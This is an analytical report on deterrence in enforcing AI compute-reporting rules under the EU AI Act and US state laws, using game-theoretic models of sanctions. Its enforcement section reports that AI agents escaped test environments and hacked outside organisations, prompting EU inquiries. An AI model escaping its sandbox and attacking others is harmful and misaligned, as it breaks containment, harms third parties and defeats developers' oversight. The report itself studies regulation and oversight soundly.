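# Deterrence under incomplete information in the enforcement of AI compute-reporting rules

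## What compute-reporting rules require and why enforcing them is hard

A compute-reporting rule creates a legal duty to tell a public authority about the training of a large artificial intelligence (AI) model, or about the computer cluster used to train it, once the training run or cluster exceeds a set size. Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes. Since 2023, governments in Europe and the United States have included compute thresholds in several rules on the most capable models. They use size as an early warning because a very large training run may produce a model that can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or that escapes its developer's control.

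A developer can break a compute-reporting rule without doing much harm, for example by filing a notification some weeks late or leaving part of the work out of the count. Most of these minor breaches probably come from a limited developer, one that made a mistake or wanted to save itself trouble and plans nothing worse. But a determined developer, one carrying out a prohibited or dangerous project, has good reason to commit the same breach, and from outside the two look alike. The regulator could respond with a severe sanction, meaning a penalty far larger than the harm of the breach, such as a very large fine or an order to stop training. That would also burden the regulator, and it is a poor result if the developer was merely careless. Economists and political scientists have modelled similar problems for decades, mostly for states and their weapons. How well their models fit companies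 and training runs depends first on what the rules require.

### Training compute as a legal trigger

Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters, often hundreds of billions of them, through a very large number of arithmetic operations. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It differs from a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second.

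Suppose a developer trains a model on ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, and that training runs them at 40 per cent of that speed. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second, so they reach a total of 10^25 operations after about 29 days. The same chips would need more than nine months to reach 10^26. Another way to estimate training compute is a common rule of thumb that multiplies six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore also takes about 10^25 operations. An outsider could check one estimate against the other, but the developer holds the inputs to both.

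Compute appeals to legislators because it roughly tracks capability and developers know it early. Recital 112 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that developers allocate computing resources before training starts and can therefore tell before the run ends that a model will cross a threshold. A high threshold also exempts most companies. The findings that open the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) give this as an aim, but add that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks later and may then need separate legislation.

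A FLOP count does not show what the finished model can do, and crossing the reporting threshold hurts nobody. A missing report is therefore nearly always a minor breach by itself, and only the project behind it could make it serious.

### The rules in December 2026

The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), these are the most advanced models of the day and models of equivalent impact, which only a handful of companies develop, and the Act initially uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose.

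The reporting duty is set out in the European Commission's *Article 52*, an online edition of the law as amended up to July 2026. A provider (the Act's term, roughly, for the developer) must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. Since the two weeks can start before the model meets the condition, a developer can be late while training is still under way. The notification must include information showing that the model meets the condition. The provider may also argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject that argument. If the Commission learns of a model that meets the condition without having been notified, it can designate it as a model with systemic risk.

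Developers have a motive to avoid reporting because it brings further obligations. Providers of models in the category must assess and mitigate systemic risks. Speaking to journalists in Lisbon, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, also listed testing by outside experts, monitoring after release and incident reporting, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Even a company with no bad intentions might therefore prefer to stay under the threshold.

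Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the ceiling is €600 million. The same ceiling applies whether a provider breaks a duty under the Act, gives misleading answers to a request for information, ignores a corrective measure or refuses access to a model for evaluation. Negligence is enough, so the Commission can fine a late notifier without proving a hidden purpose. But it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate, and purpose probably matters a good deal at that stage. The provider has a right to be heard first, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In its own account of its powers, the Commission notes that it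 can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn or recalled, but does not mention ordering a halt to a training run.

Three American states have passed laws with a higher threshold, 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment finalizing New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first state law to require independent safety audits. All three laws put their heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", defined as those that have trained or begun to train a model above the threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

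| Law | Threshold | What the developer must file | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notification that a model meets the threshold, with evidence | Two weeks at most after meeting it or knowing that it will | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General |
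| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Similar documents, plus a disclosure statement | Incidents: 72 hours or 24 hours; statement before developing or operating a model | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing statement | State Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services for the statement |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Similar documents, a disclosure statement and, from 2028, a yearly independent audit | Incidents: 72 hours or 24 hours; statement from January 2027 | $1 million, then up to $3 million | State Attorney General |

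The California penalty comes from a California Legislature analysis of the bill, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives the same maximum. The Illinois duties come from the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the penalties from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

Only the European duty is strictly a compute-reporting rule. The state laws use compute to determine which developers are covered, but those developers report on their safety procedures, risk assessments and accidents. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* comes closest to an exception. It bars large frontier developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, so the state learns from the filing that a company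 has become a large frontier developer. The Act requires the statement to list names, addresses, owners and contact persons, but not a compute figure or a description of a training run. The new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, and a compute figure would be easy to add.

The state penalties are also small for these companies. One million dollars is 0.2 per cent of the minimum revenue for a "large" developer, and a year without a required disclosure statement costs $365,000 in daily penalties. New York's million-dollar penalties apply only to large frontier developers, and according to the California analysis, California's have the same limit. A well-funded startup with little revenue could therefore train a model with more than 10^26 operations and avoid those penalties even if it released the model without the required transparency report. The EU is thus the most important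 case for a study of severe sanctions.

The United States nearly adopted a strict rule of its own. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The state laws adopted or at least match that threshold, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation to implement the order. It would have required companies to report quarterly on training runs above the threshold and on very large computing clusters, whatever their use. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the regulation. None of the four laws in the table requires reporting on clusters.

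### Small breaches and what they can hide

Suppose a developer reserves the machines in March for a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP but doesn't notify the Commission until May. Its lawyers may have thought the notification period starts when training ends, which is an easy misreading of Article 52. Or the developer may have delayed on purpose, to finish the run and move copies of the model out of reach before the Commission could ask about it. Either way, the Commission receives a notification some weeks late.

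A count just under the threshold is harder to judge. The state laws include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good answers) in the total. A developer that uses 9.2 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has a total of 1.07 × 10^26, which is over the 10^26 threshold. If it counts only the original run, it will believe it is 8 per cent below the threshold and file nothing. Engineers can disagree in good faith about what belongs in the total, but a developer that knows its model has dangerous capabilities could split the training into parts deliberately to avoid the requirements for published frameworks, audits and incident reports.

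The undeclared cluster is the one case here that current laws do not cover, though it would have been a breach under the Commerce Department's proposal. A company that buys a smaller firm may not realise that the firm's data centre is large enough to report. Or it may deliberately hide a second site to train a model it has told the government it will not train. The undeclared cluster is arguably the most worrying of these cases, because a late notice conceals one run for a few weeks, while a hidden cluster can be used for many runs.

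### Enforcement up to December 2026

The EU's duties for model providers have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues with developers and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the first formal requests went out on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers before the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises them), found the office's earlier approach very cooperative. He reads the requests as a sign that it now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk.

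In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. By October the press was writing about an EU investigation, and lawyers were disputing the reach of the Act (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the lawyers argue that the Act covers models on the market but not models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model gets out and affects the EU market. This answer complicates compute reporting, because Article 52 can require a notification in the middle of a training run, long before any sale. A developer that means to keep a model for internal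 use could say that it never had to submit one.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. ECO reports Virkkunen's explanation that the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture, had learned of some cases from the newspapers, and suspected that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. If a regulator can miss a hack with outside victims, it will more easily miss a training run that has none. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which several civil-society groups say that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims such as those on compute use.

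Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, from unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The article also warns that the cases could raise tensions with President Trump, who accuses the EU of aiming its technology laws at American firms. A sanction therefore carries political risk for the regulator even when the law plainly allows it. News coverage up to early December shows no EU fine on any provider of a general-purpose model, and the reported questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concern incidents, testing and monitoring. It is still unclear how the Commission would treat a breach of the notification duty alone.

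The procedure for fines was still unfinished in the autumn. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that give the Commission five years to impose a fine, restart that period after any of six investigative steps, and cap the total at ten years. These rules help against concealment, since a hidden run may be discovered late, but they do nothing to stop a run in progress.

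The United States offers even less evidence about enforcement. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027. California's SB 53 does not require developers to file a compute report, so a case there could involve compute reporting only indirectly, for instance if a company above the threshold had published no framework. Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that several states were also investigating the agent incidents.

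### Types, beliefs and threats

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices in which each side's best move depends on what the other does, a developer's type is the set of private facts about it, above all its intentions, that determine how it will act. Most of the reasoning needs only two types, limited and determined, although real companies vary more than that and may change their minds.

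The regulator does not know the type, but it can hold a belief about it in the form of a probability. The prior belief is the probability before the developer has done anything informative, and the posterior belief is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, leads from one to the other. Let p be the prior probability that a developer is determined, let d be the chance that a determined developer notifies late, and let m be the chance that a limited developer does. After a late notification, the probability that the developer is determined is

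p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × m).

In an invented example, one developer in twenty is determined (p = 0.05), determined developers are late 60 per cent of the time, and limited ones are late 10 per cent of the time. The posterior probability that a late developer is determined is then 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.095), or 24 per cent. This is almost five times the prior, but about three in four late developers are still harmless. How much the regulator learns from lateness depends on the gap between the two lateness rates, d and m. If both types were late equally often, the posterior would equal the prior and the regulator would learn nothing.

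A doctor can use the same formula to infer a disease from a symptom, but a determined developer, unlike a disease, can choose what signs it shows. If it expects the regulator to act on late notifications, it may notify on time and lie about the contents. The 60 per cent then falls towards zero, and the old calculation no longer works. The models are therefore solved for an equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs in which neither the regulator nor any developer would gain by acting differently, and the regulator's interpretation of a late notice matches what developers actually do.

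In a separating equilibrium, the types act differently, so the regulator can tell them apart. Suppose that an honest notification would bring inspectors who would find the dangerous project and shut it down. Determined developers then never notify, while limited ones always do because the paperwork takes them little effort. A regulator that later finds an unreported run knows that the developer is determined. In a pooling equilibrium, the types act alike. If the regulator files notifications without checking them, a determined developer loses nothing by sending one with a false description, and the regulator can't infer a developer's type from a punctual notification. Many situations lie in between, such as the 24 per cent example, where the developer's conduct changes the regulator's belief about its type but leaves some uncertainty.

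The regulator can try screening, which means setting terms under which different types of developer would make different choices. Signalling is when a developer acts to change the regulator's belief, for example by opening its computing records before anyone asks.

A threat is credible if whoever made it would still want to carry it out after someone defied it. Suppose the Commission announced that it would impose the maximum fine for every notification that arrived a day late. When the first late notification arrived, it would have to choose between a long court case over a minor breach and a private letter. If it would prefer the letter, a developer that can foresee this has no reason to fear the fine. A commitment is an arrangement that makes the regulator carry out a threat even when it would rather not. Article 101 contains no such arrangement, because the Commission "may" impose a fine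 but is not required to, and any fine must be proportionate.

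## Why a severe penalty for a small breach is hard to believe

The Commission's freedom to impose a small fine, or none, would matter less if the possibility of a very large one were enough to make developers comply. The standard economic theory of punishment gives some reason to expect this, but it assumes that the authority will punish the offenders it catches, which is doubtful when the breach is small.

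### How a large fine could replace inspection

The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of his article from 1968, treats breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits an offence if it promises more than the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Let g be the gain from the offence, p the probability that the authority detects and punishes it, and F the fine. In Becker's model a punished offender pays the fine but keeps the gain. If the offender is neutral towards risk, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome, the offence is worth g − p × F. The fine therefore deters when

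p × F > g.

Suppose a developer would save €2 million by not notifying the Commission of a training run. If the Commission detects half of such breaches, any fine above €4 million is enough to deter the developer. If it detects one in a hundred, the fine must exceed €200 million. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, which would be enough even if the Commission detected only one breach in 250.

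Detection requires inspectors, while a fine mostly transfers money from one party to another. Becker concludes that when offenders are neutral towards risk, society loses least by letting the probability of detection fall close to zero and raising the fine to compensate. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, an essay from 1970 (Stigler 1974), starts from the same arithmetic: a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine is an expected punishment of $100, and the state could often raise the fine without spending more. For compute reporting, this would mean an AI Office with few inspectors and a very high maximum fine.

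Becker noted that offenders who like risk respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to a proportionally higher fine, so for them a large fine is a poor replacement for inspection. The studies he cites of seven American felonies suggest that many offenders do like risk. It is unclear whether AI companies do, since their lawyers and directors probably weigh risks differently from those offenders. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so a startup with few assets may not care whether the maximum fine is €15 million or €150 million.

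Becker also notes that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is very high. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England, the law allowed the death penalty for many lesser offences, but it was seldom carried out. Becker treats this reluctance as raising the cost of obtaining convictions. It also weakens deterrence directly, because an offender who knows that courts hesitate will expect less than p times the statutory penalty.

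### Working backwards from the breach

The formula assumes that a fixed fine, F, follows automatically from detection, but in practice the authority decides after the breach whether to impose it. *Subgame Perfect Punishment for Repeat Offenders* (Emons, 2002) examines what happens when an authority cannot commit to a punishment in advance.

The regulator first announces a fine, and the developer then decides whether to break the rule. If the regulator discovers a breach, it decides whether to impose the fine. Game theorists solve such a problem by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first and then what someone who foresees it would do earlier.

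By the last step, the breach has already happened, so no fine can prevent it. Economists usually count a fine as a transfer that makes society neither richer nor poorer, so a regulator that cares about society's welfare gains nothing by collecting it. If collecting it costs even a little, the regulator is better off not doing so. The developer can work this out at the second step, so it breaks the rule. The announcement at the first step therefore has no effect, whatever the size of the fine. Emons concludes that the usual results on deterrence rest on "empty threats".

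Boadway and Marceau (1993), in *Time-Consistent Criminal Sanctions*, reach a similar result in a single-period model. An authority that can commit to a policy chooses the highest possible sanction and spends as little as it can on detection, as in Becker. An authority that cannot commit sets a minimal sanction and makes no effort to enforce the rules, presumably because there is little point in paying inspectors to find breaches that nobody will punish. Boadway and Marceau offer this as a reason governments rarely combine huge penalties with almost no inspection. They also find that the extreme outcome without commitment can disappear when enforcement lasts many periods and the authority can build a reputation.

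Real authorities do punish people, so the simplest version of the argument must leave something out. Emons suggests that a government may have a reason to punish after the breach because it wants the revenue or because citizens value seeing wrongdoers punished. Revenue could make a fine on an AI developer more believable, but not an order to stop training, which brings in no money. A third reason, more important for compute reporting, is that a sanction may prevent a later and larger harm, so the regulator has something to gain even though the breach is over. The threat is empty only when the regulator would lose more by punishing than it could still gain.

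### What punishing costs a regulator

A severe sanction is likely to end in court, because a company facing a €600 million penalty has a strong reason to challenge it before the Court of Justice. The case would occupy the regulator's lawyers and technical staff, who could otherwise be checking more developers. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats, Schelling observes that even people who guard their rights jealously will overlook a minor transgression because litigation is expensive.

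Political resistance would also make a severe penalty harder to impose. If President Trump objected, the Commission would find a fine for a late form much harder to defend than one for the hacks by escaped AI agents, which had outside victims.

A regulator may also lose cooperation. The Commission depends heavily on what developers tell it. A company that receives a huge fine for a late notice may answer only the questions it must, and only through its lawyers, and other companies may do the same. Stigler adds that the public loses confidence in enforcement when an authority punishes innocent people, and a limited developer that made an honest mistake is close to innocent.

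Finally, the state may rely on the company it would be punishing. Becker points out that most punishments other than fines hurt people besides the offender. An order to stop training or withdraw a model could harm hospitals, businesses and public agencies that use the developer's products. *Optimal Regulation without Commitment* (Dovis and Kirpalani, 2019) describes how regulators often depart from their stated rules under pressure after the event, and gives bailouts of financial firms as an example. A government might be lenient with an AI developer whose services it needs. The comparison with banks is limited, because a failing bank can cause others to fail within days, while a late compute report creates no emergency by itself. The Commission can also choose a fine that the company will survive.

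These costs matter more to some regulators than to others. Stigler complains that enforcement agencies do not fully account for the costs they impose on the people they regulate. An AI Office that ignored the harm to a developer and its customers would find it easier to punish than a government that had to answer for both. The Commission has not yet fined such a developer, so any estimate of these costs is still a guess.

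### Why the penalty should grow with the breach

Even if the regulator were willing to impose the maximum fine for every breach, the fine would give a firm that had already committed a small breach no reason to avoid a larger one. Stigler's essay gives the example of a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 and so may as well take $5,000. Economists call the incentive to stop at a smaller offence marginal deterrence, and it depends on the difference between the penalties.

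Suppose a developer has missed the notification deadline by two days and expects the maximum fine. Filing late would reveal the breach and bring a certain fine of €600 million. If the Commission detects half of hidden runs and imposes the same fine, the expected fine for hiding the run is only €300 million. Imposing the maximum fine for every breach would therefore push careless developers towards concealment. Because Article 101 has a single ceiling, the Commission can preserve marginal deterrence only by keeping fines for smaller infringements well below it.

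Garvie and Keeler (1994), who studied regulators' enforcement choices, list marginal deterrence among several reasons why maximum fines may be a mistake. Stigler concludes that both the penalty and the chance of detection must rise with the seriousness of the offence. Because heavy penalties are costly to the state, he also considers them unnecessary for a first offender who broke the rule almost by accident and is unlikely to do so again. Most limited developers fit that description.

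A severe penalty can also be hard to believe when the offender may offend again. In Emons's model, an offender has a fixed amount of wealth and two opportunities to offend. The cheapest way to deter both offences is to threaten to take all of that wealth after the first. But if the authority did so, it would have nothing left to threaten the offender with. When the second offence would do enough harm, the authority therefore prefers to take less than it threatened, so that the offender still has something to lose. A regulator might hesitate to bankrupt a developer over a late report for the same reason. This reasoning doesn't apply to an order to stop training, which can prevent the later harm directly even if the developer has nothing left to lose.

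### Small steps that never provoke a response

If a regulator overlooks small breaches, developers can exploit this by committing several, each slightly worse than the last. Schelling calls this salami tactics, and illustrates it with a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet submerged, then stands up, then wades, then goes a little deeper. No step seems different enough from the one before to justify a confrontation, and soon the parents are telling the child not to swim out of sight.

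According to Schelling, the tactic works because nearly every commitment is vague in its details and has some threshold below which nobody enforces it. An adversary can probe for that threshold and, if it meets resistance, pass the probe off as an accident. If nobody objects, it repeats the step and treats it as a precedent. Small violations of a truce can grow this way without any single one seeming worth a war.

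A developer could file its first notification three weeks late and its second two months late, then leave fine-tuning out of the count for a third model, and finally fail to report a run at all. Suppose each lapse does €1 million of harm and a court case costs €20 million. The regulator overlooks each lapse because a case would cost more than the harm from that lapse. After thirty lapses, the harm has reached €30 million, more than one case would have cost. The regulator would have gone to court at the start if it had known that twenty-nine more lapses were coming, but a developer can keep it from finding out by making each one look like an isolated mistake.

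Salami tactics can fail. Schelling's example is the Soviet Union, which advanced by small steps in Cuba for a long time, apparently unaware that American patience had a limit. He suggests that a country can make loopholes less inviting by sometimes reacting when it doesn't need to. A regulator has less room than a state to be unpredictable, because courts can overturn a disproportionate fine. But it can rely on dates and deadlines in a statute, which are much clearer than the line between wading and swimming. The rules on what to include in a compute total are less clear, so salami tactics are probably easier there than with filing dates.

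### A numerical example

The following example is original to this report and shows the regulator's problem in its simplest form. The numbers are invented and could stand for millions of euros.

A developer chooses whether to break a compute-reporting rule. If it complies, both it and the regulator get a payoff of zero. If it breaks the rule, the regulator detects the breach half the time, and can then impose one severe sanction or do nothing. The breach does a harm of 1, which a sanction undoes. Imposing the sanction lowers the regulator's payoff by 20, whether or not the developer is determined. After a breach, a determined developer later causes a further loss of 100 unless the regulator sanctions it.

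| | Limited developer | Determined developer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's result from an unpunished breach | +2 | +120 |
| Developer's result from a punished breach | −50 | −50 |
| Regulator's loss if it imposes the sanction | 20 | 20 |
| Regulator's loss if it does not | 1 | 101 |

The figure of −50 already includes whatever the developer hoped to gain. In Becker's model, the offender keeps the gain and pays a separate fine, so the equivalent fine is 52 for the limited developer and 170 for the determined one.

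Suppose for now that the regulator knows the developer's type. Backward induction starts with the regulator's decision after it detects a breach. Imposing a sanction means a loss of 20 for the regulator. It prevents a loss of 1 if the developer is limited and 101 if the developer is determined, so the regulator sanctions only a determined developer.

A limited developer foresees that it will escape punishment even if the regulator catches it. Breaking the rule is worth 2 and complying is worth nothing, so it breaks the rule and ignores the threat. If it believed that every detected breach would bring the sanction, it would expect

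½ × 2 + ½ × (−50) = −24

and would comply. It would take very little to change its mind: a chance of more than one in thirteen that the regulator would punish a detected breach is enough. The regulator would gain as well if it could make the threat believable. Limited developers would then comply, and it would avoid the harm of 1 without ever paying the 20. But when it faces a limited developer that has already broken the rule, it still prefers to do nothing.

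A determined developer has every reason to believe the threat, but breaks the rule anyway, because it expects

½ × 120 + ½ × (−50) = 35.

Although the sanction does not deter a determined developer, it reduces the regulator's average loss per determined developer from 101 to 60.5, because the regulator loses 101 half the time and 20 the other half. To deter this developer as well, the regulator would need to detect more than about 71 per cent of breaches, or impose a sanction that left the developer more than 120 worse off.

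The result depends on the sanction greatly reducing the regulator's own payoff. If the regulator could also impose a small fine that reduced its payoff by 0.5, undid the harm and left the developer at −5, it would use that fine against a limited developer. The limited developer would then expect −1.5 from a breach, so it would comply. The small fine would not stop a determined developer, and the loss of 100 would still follow. The example omits the small fine to focus on the severe sanction.

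It also assumes the regulator has knowledge that real regulators lack. A limited developer can ignore the severe sanction only if it is sure that the regulator will not mistake it for a determined developer.

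## How a small breach can justify a severe sanction

A regulator loses something by punishing a developer, and it seldom knows whether that developer is limited or determined. Gurantz and Hirsch (2017), in *Fear, Appeasement, and the Effectiveness of Deterrence*, show that doubt about an opponent's intentions can make an otherwise empty threat believable.

Gurantz and Hirsch study a government that threatens war to prevent a transgression. Under certain conditions, even a very minor transgression serves as a test of whether the adversary will be belligerent later. The threat is then credible even though the adversary was unlikely to be belligerent in the first place. They find that fear can leave the threatening government better off because it makes deterrence possible. They apply the model to several historical cases and show that the results hold in various extensions. Their model is about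 conflict between governments, and the application to AI developers below is original to this report.

### How a transgression becomes a test

In the model, a challenger may commit the transgression, and a defender wants to prevent it. The version below is a simplified reconstruction, and its moves and payoffs may differ from Gurantz and Hirsch's.

1. The challenger knows its own type. A limited challenger wants only what the transgression itself brings, while a belligerent one also plans a larger attack. The defender has only a prior belief about which of them it faces.
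2. The challenger decides whether to transgress.
3. If it does, the defender either goes to war or lets the matter pass.
4. If the defender lets it pass, a belligerent challenger goes on to the larger attack from a stronger position.

Gurantz and Hirsch give the transgression both intrinsic value, which is what the challenger gains from the thing itself, and military value, which is the advantage it gains for a later conflict. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, Germany regained full control of its own territory, which it wanted even apart from any later conflict. It could also fortify its border with France, which made it harder for France to help its allies in eastern Europe.

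A transgression's military value makes a later attack more dangerous, so the defender has a reason to fight early. That value also gives a belligerent challenger a reason to transgress even if it expects war in response, because it expects to fight eventually and wants the better position. A limited challenger has no use for that position and won't risk a war over something small.

Suppose everyone expects the defender to respond to a transgression with war. Limited challengers then stay away, and only belligerent ones transgress. A defender that sees a transgression can conclude that its opponent is belligerent and that letting the matter pass means fighting a stronger enemy later. War now is the better choice, so the expectation is correct. A small transgression even strengthens the defender's inference, because hardly anyone would risk a war for so little unless they wanted something more.

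A small breach can justify a severe sanction only if the sanction is painful enough to deter limited challengers but not all belligerent ones. The defender must also prefer fighting a belligerent challenger to leaving it alone. And limited challengers must seldom breach the rules by mistake, or a breach would be weak evidence that the challenger is belligerent.

### The belief at which punishing becomes rational

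In compute reporting, the transgression is a minor breach, the response is a severe sanction, and the larger attack is whatever a determined developer later does with its model. Let h be the harm from the breach, H the later loss that a determined developer causes, c the regulator's loss from imposing the sanction, and q the regulator's posterior belief that the developer is determined.

A regulator that overlooks the breach expects to lose h + q × H. If it imposes the sanction, it loses c. It therefore does best to punish when

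q ≥ (c − h) / H.

In the example from the previous section, c is 20, h is 1 and H is 100, so the threshold is (20 − 1) / 100, or 19 per cent. Punishment is justified if the regulator believes there is about a one-in-five chance that the developer is determined, because the later loss is five times what the regulator loses by punishing.

The more the sanction hurts the regulator, the more confident the regulator must be that the developer is determined. If the sanction lowered the regulator's payoff by 50 instead of 20, the regulator would need a belief of 49 per cent. If the sanction lowered it by only 5, a belief of 4 per cent would be enough, and a regulator that already thought one developer in twenty was determined would punish any breach, even if it learned nothing from the breach. The test matters between these two cases, when the prior belief is too low to justify the sanction and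 the breach must raise it to the threshold.

### Two outcomes that sustain themselves

Suppose that 5 per cent of developers are determined and that a developer that means to comply has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the rule by mistake (the accident rate). As before, the regulator detects half of all breaches.

Consider first what happens if developers expect the regulator to punish every breach it detects. A limited developer would expect −24 from a deliberate breach, so it tries to comply. A determined developer still expects +35 and breaks the rule. Among 1,000 developers, the 50 determined ones breach on purpose and between nine and ten of the 950 limited ones breach by accident. The probability that a developer in breach is determined is

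0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.84.

The chance of detection is the same for both types of developer, so it cancels out. At a probability of 84 per cent, the regulator expects to lose 85 if it overlooks the breach and 20 if it punishes it. It therefore punishes, as developers expected, and the threat is credible.

Now suppose that developers expect no punishment. Breaking the rule is worth 2 to a limited developer and 120 to a determined one, so all of them break it. The regulator learns nothing from a breach that everyone commits, and its belief stays at 5 per cent. Its expected loss is 6 if it overlooks the breach and 20 if it imposes the sanction, so it leaves the developer alone, and the developers' expectation is again correct.

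The severe and lenient outcomes are both equilibria, with the same developers, law and available sanction. In the severe outcome, a late notification is strong evidence of a dangerous project. In the lenient outcome it is no evidence of one, because careless developers also notify late.

The threat did not seem credible when the regulator knew that it was facing a limited developer. Here the regulator cannot tell whether a developer that breaks the rule is limited or determined. In a chapter on military threats, Schelling notes that it need not make much difference how much a threat would hurt its maker, provided the other side believes it. His example is a pedestrian who stops trucks by walking in front of them. In the severe outcome, developers' belief in the threat also gives the regulator its reason to carry it out, because that belief changes which developers are left to punish. The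 regulator is seldom hurt by carrying out the threat, since it sanctions only about 3 per cent of all developers.

In the study of crises between states, Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025) distinguish general deterrence, which keeps a crisis from starting, from immediate deterrence, which gets an adversary to back down once it has started. According to the scholarship they summarise, a state that escalates a crisis has already taken the defender's visible characteristics into account. Fearon (2002) criticises classical deterrence theory for concentrating on the decision to attack and neglecting the strategic choices states make beforehand. By the same reasoning, a developer that breaches a rule after its lawyers have read Article 101 has already considered the fine.

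This makes a regulator's own records easy to misread. *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon, 1994) tests hypotheses from a model with incomplete information on 58 crises since 1885. In each crisis, a challenger had already threatened a state that the defender wanted to protect, so the list leaves out every challenger that decided against making a threat. In the severe outcome, 94 per cent of developers comply, but an official who read only the files on breaches would find that the threat had failed to deter five offenders out of six. The official might conclude that severe sanctions don't work and recommend dropping them, after which limited developers would start to break the rule too.

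### How fear can help the regulator

The regulator's average loss per developer is 3.1 in the severe outcome with 5 per cent determined developers, and nearly all of that loss comes from the determined ones. In the lenient outcome, the average loss is 6.0.

A regulator that could recognise each developer's type could not deter the limited developers. It would lose 4.0 on average, which is 0.9 more than the regulator that doesn't know the types loses in the severe outcome. Ignorance helps in that outcome because a limited developer cannot count on being recognised as harmless. In the lenient outcome, however, the regulator loses 2.0 more than it would if it knew the types.

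The table shows what happens as the share of determined developers changes and everything else in the example stays the same.

| Share of determined developers | Regulator's belief after a breach, if developers expect the sanction | Outcomes that can sustain themselves | Regulator's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | Lenient only | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 9% | Lenient only | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 33% | Both | 0.4 if severe, 1.5 if lenient |
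| 5% | 84% | Both | 3.1 if severe, 6.0 if lenient |
| 25% | 97% | Severe only | 15.2 |

A very small share of determined developers can be enough to make the threat credible. With an accident rate of 1 per cent, the severe outcome is possible once about one developer in 430 is determined, although this figure depends on the invented payoffs. The result fits Gurantz and Hirsch's finding that the threat can be credible even when the challenger is unlikely to be belligerent.

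Their claim that fear can benefit the defender also holds here, within limits. When no developer is determined, the regulator cannot threaten credibly, every developer breaks the rule, and the regulator's average loss is 1.0. When one developer in 200 is determined, the regulator can threaten credibly, and its average loss falls to 0.4 if the severe outcome prevails. The determined developer gives the regulator a reason to punish breaches, so the other 199 have to take the threat seriously. The advantage disappears once determined developers exceed about 1.5 per cent of all developers, because the harm they do then outweighs the better compliance of the rest.

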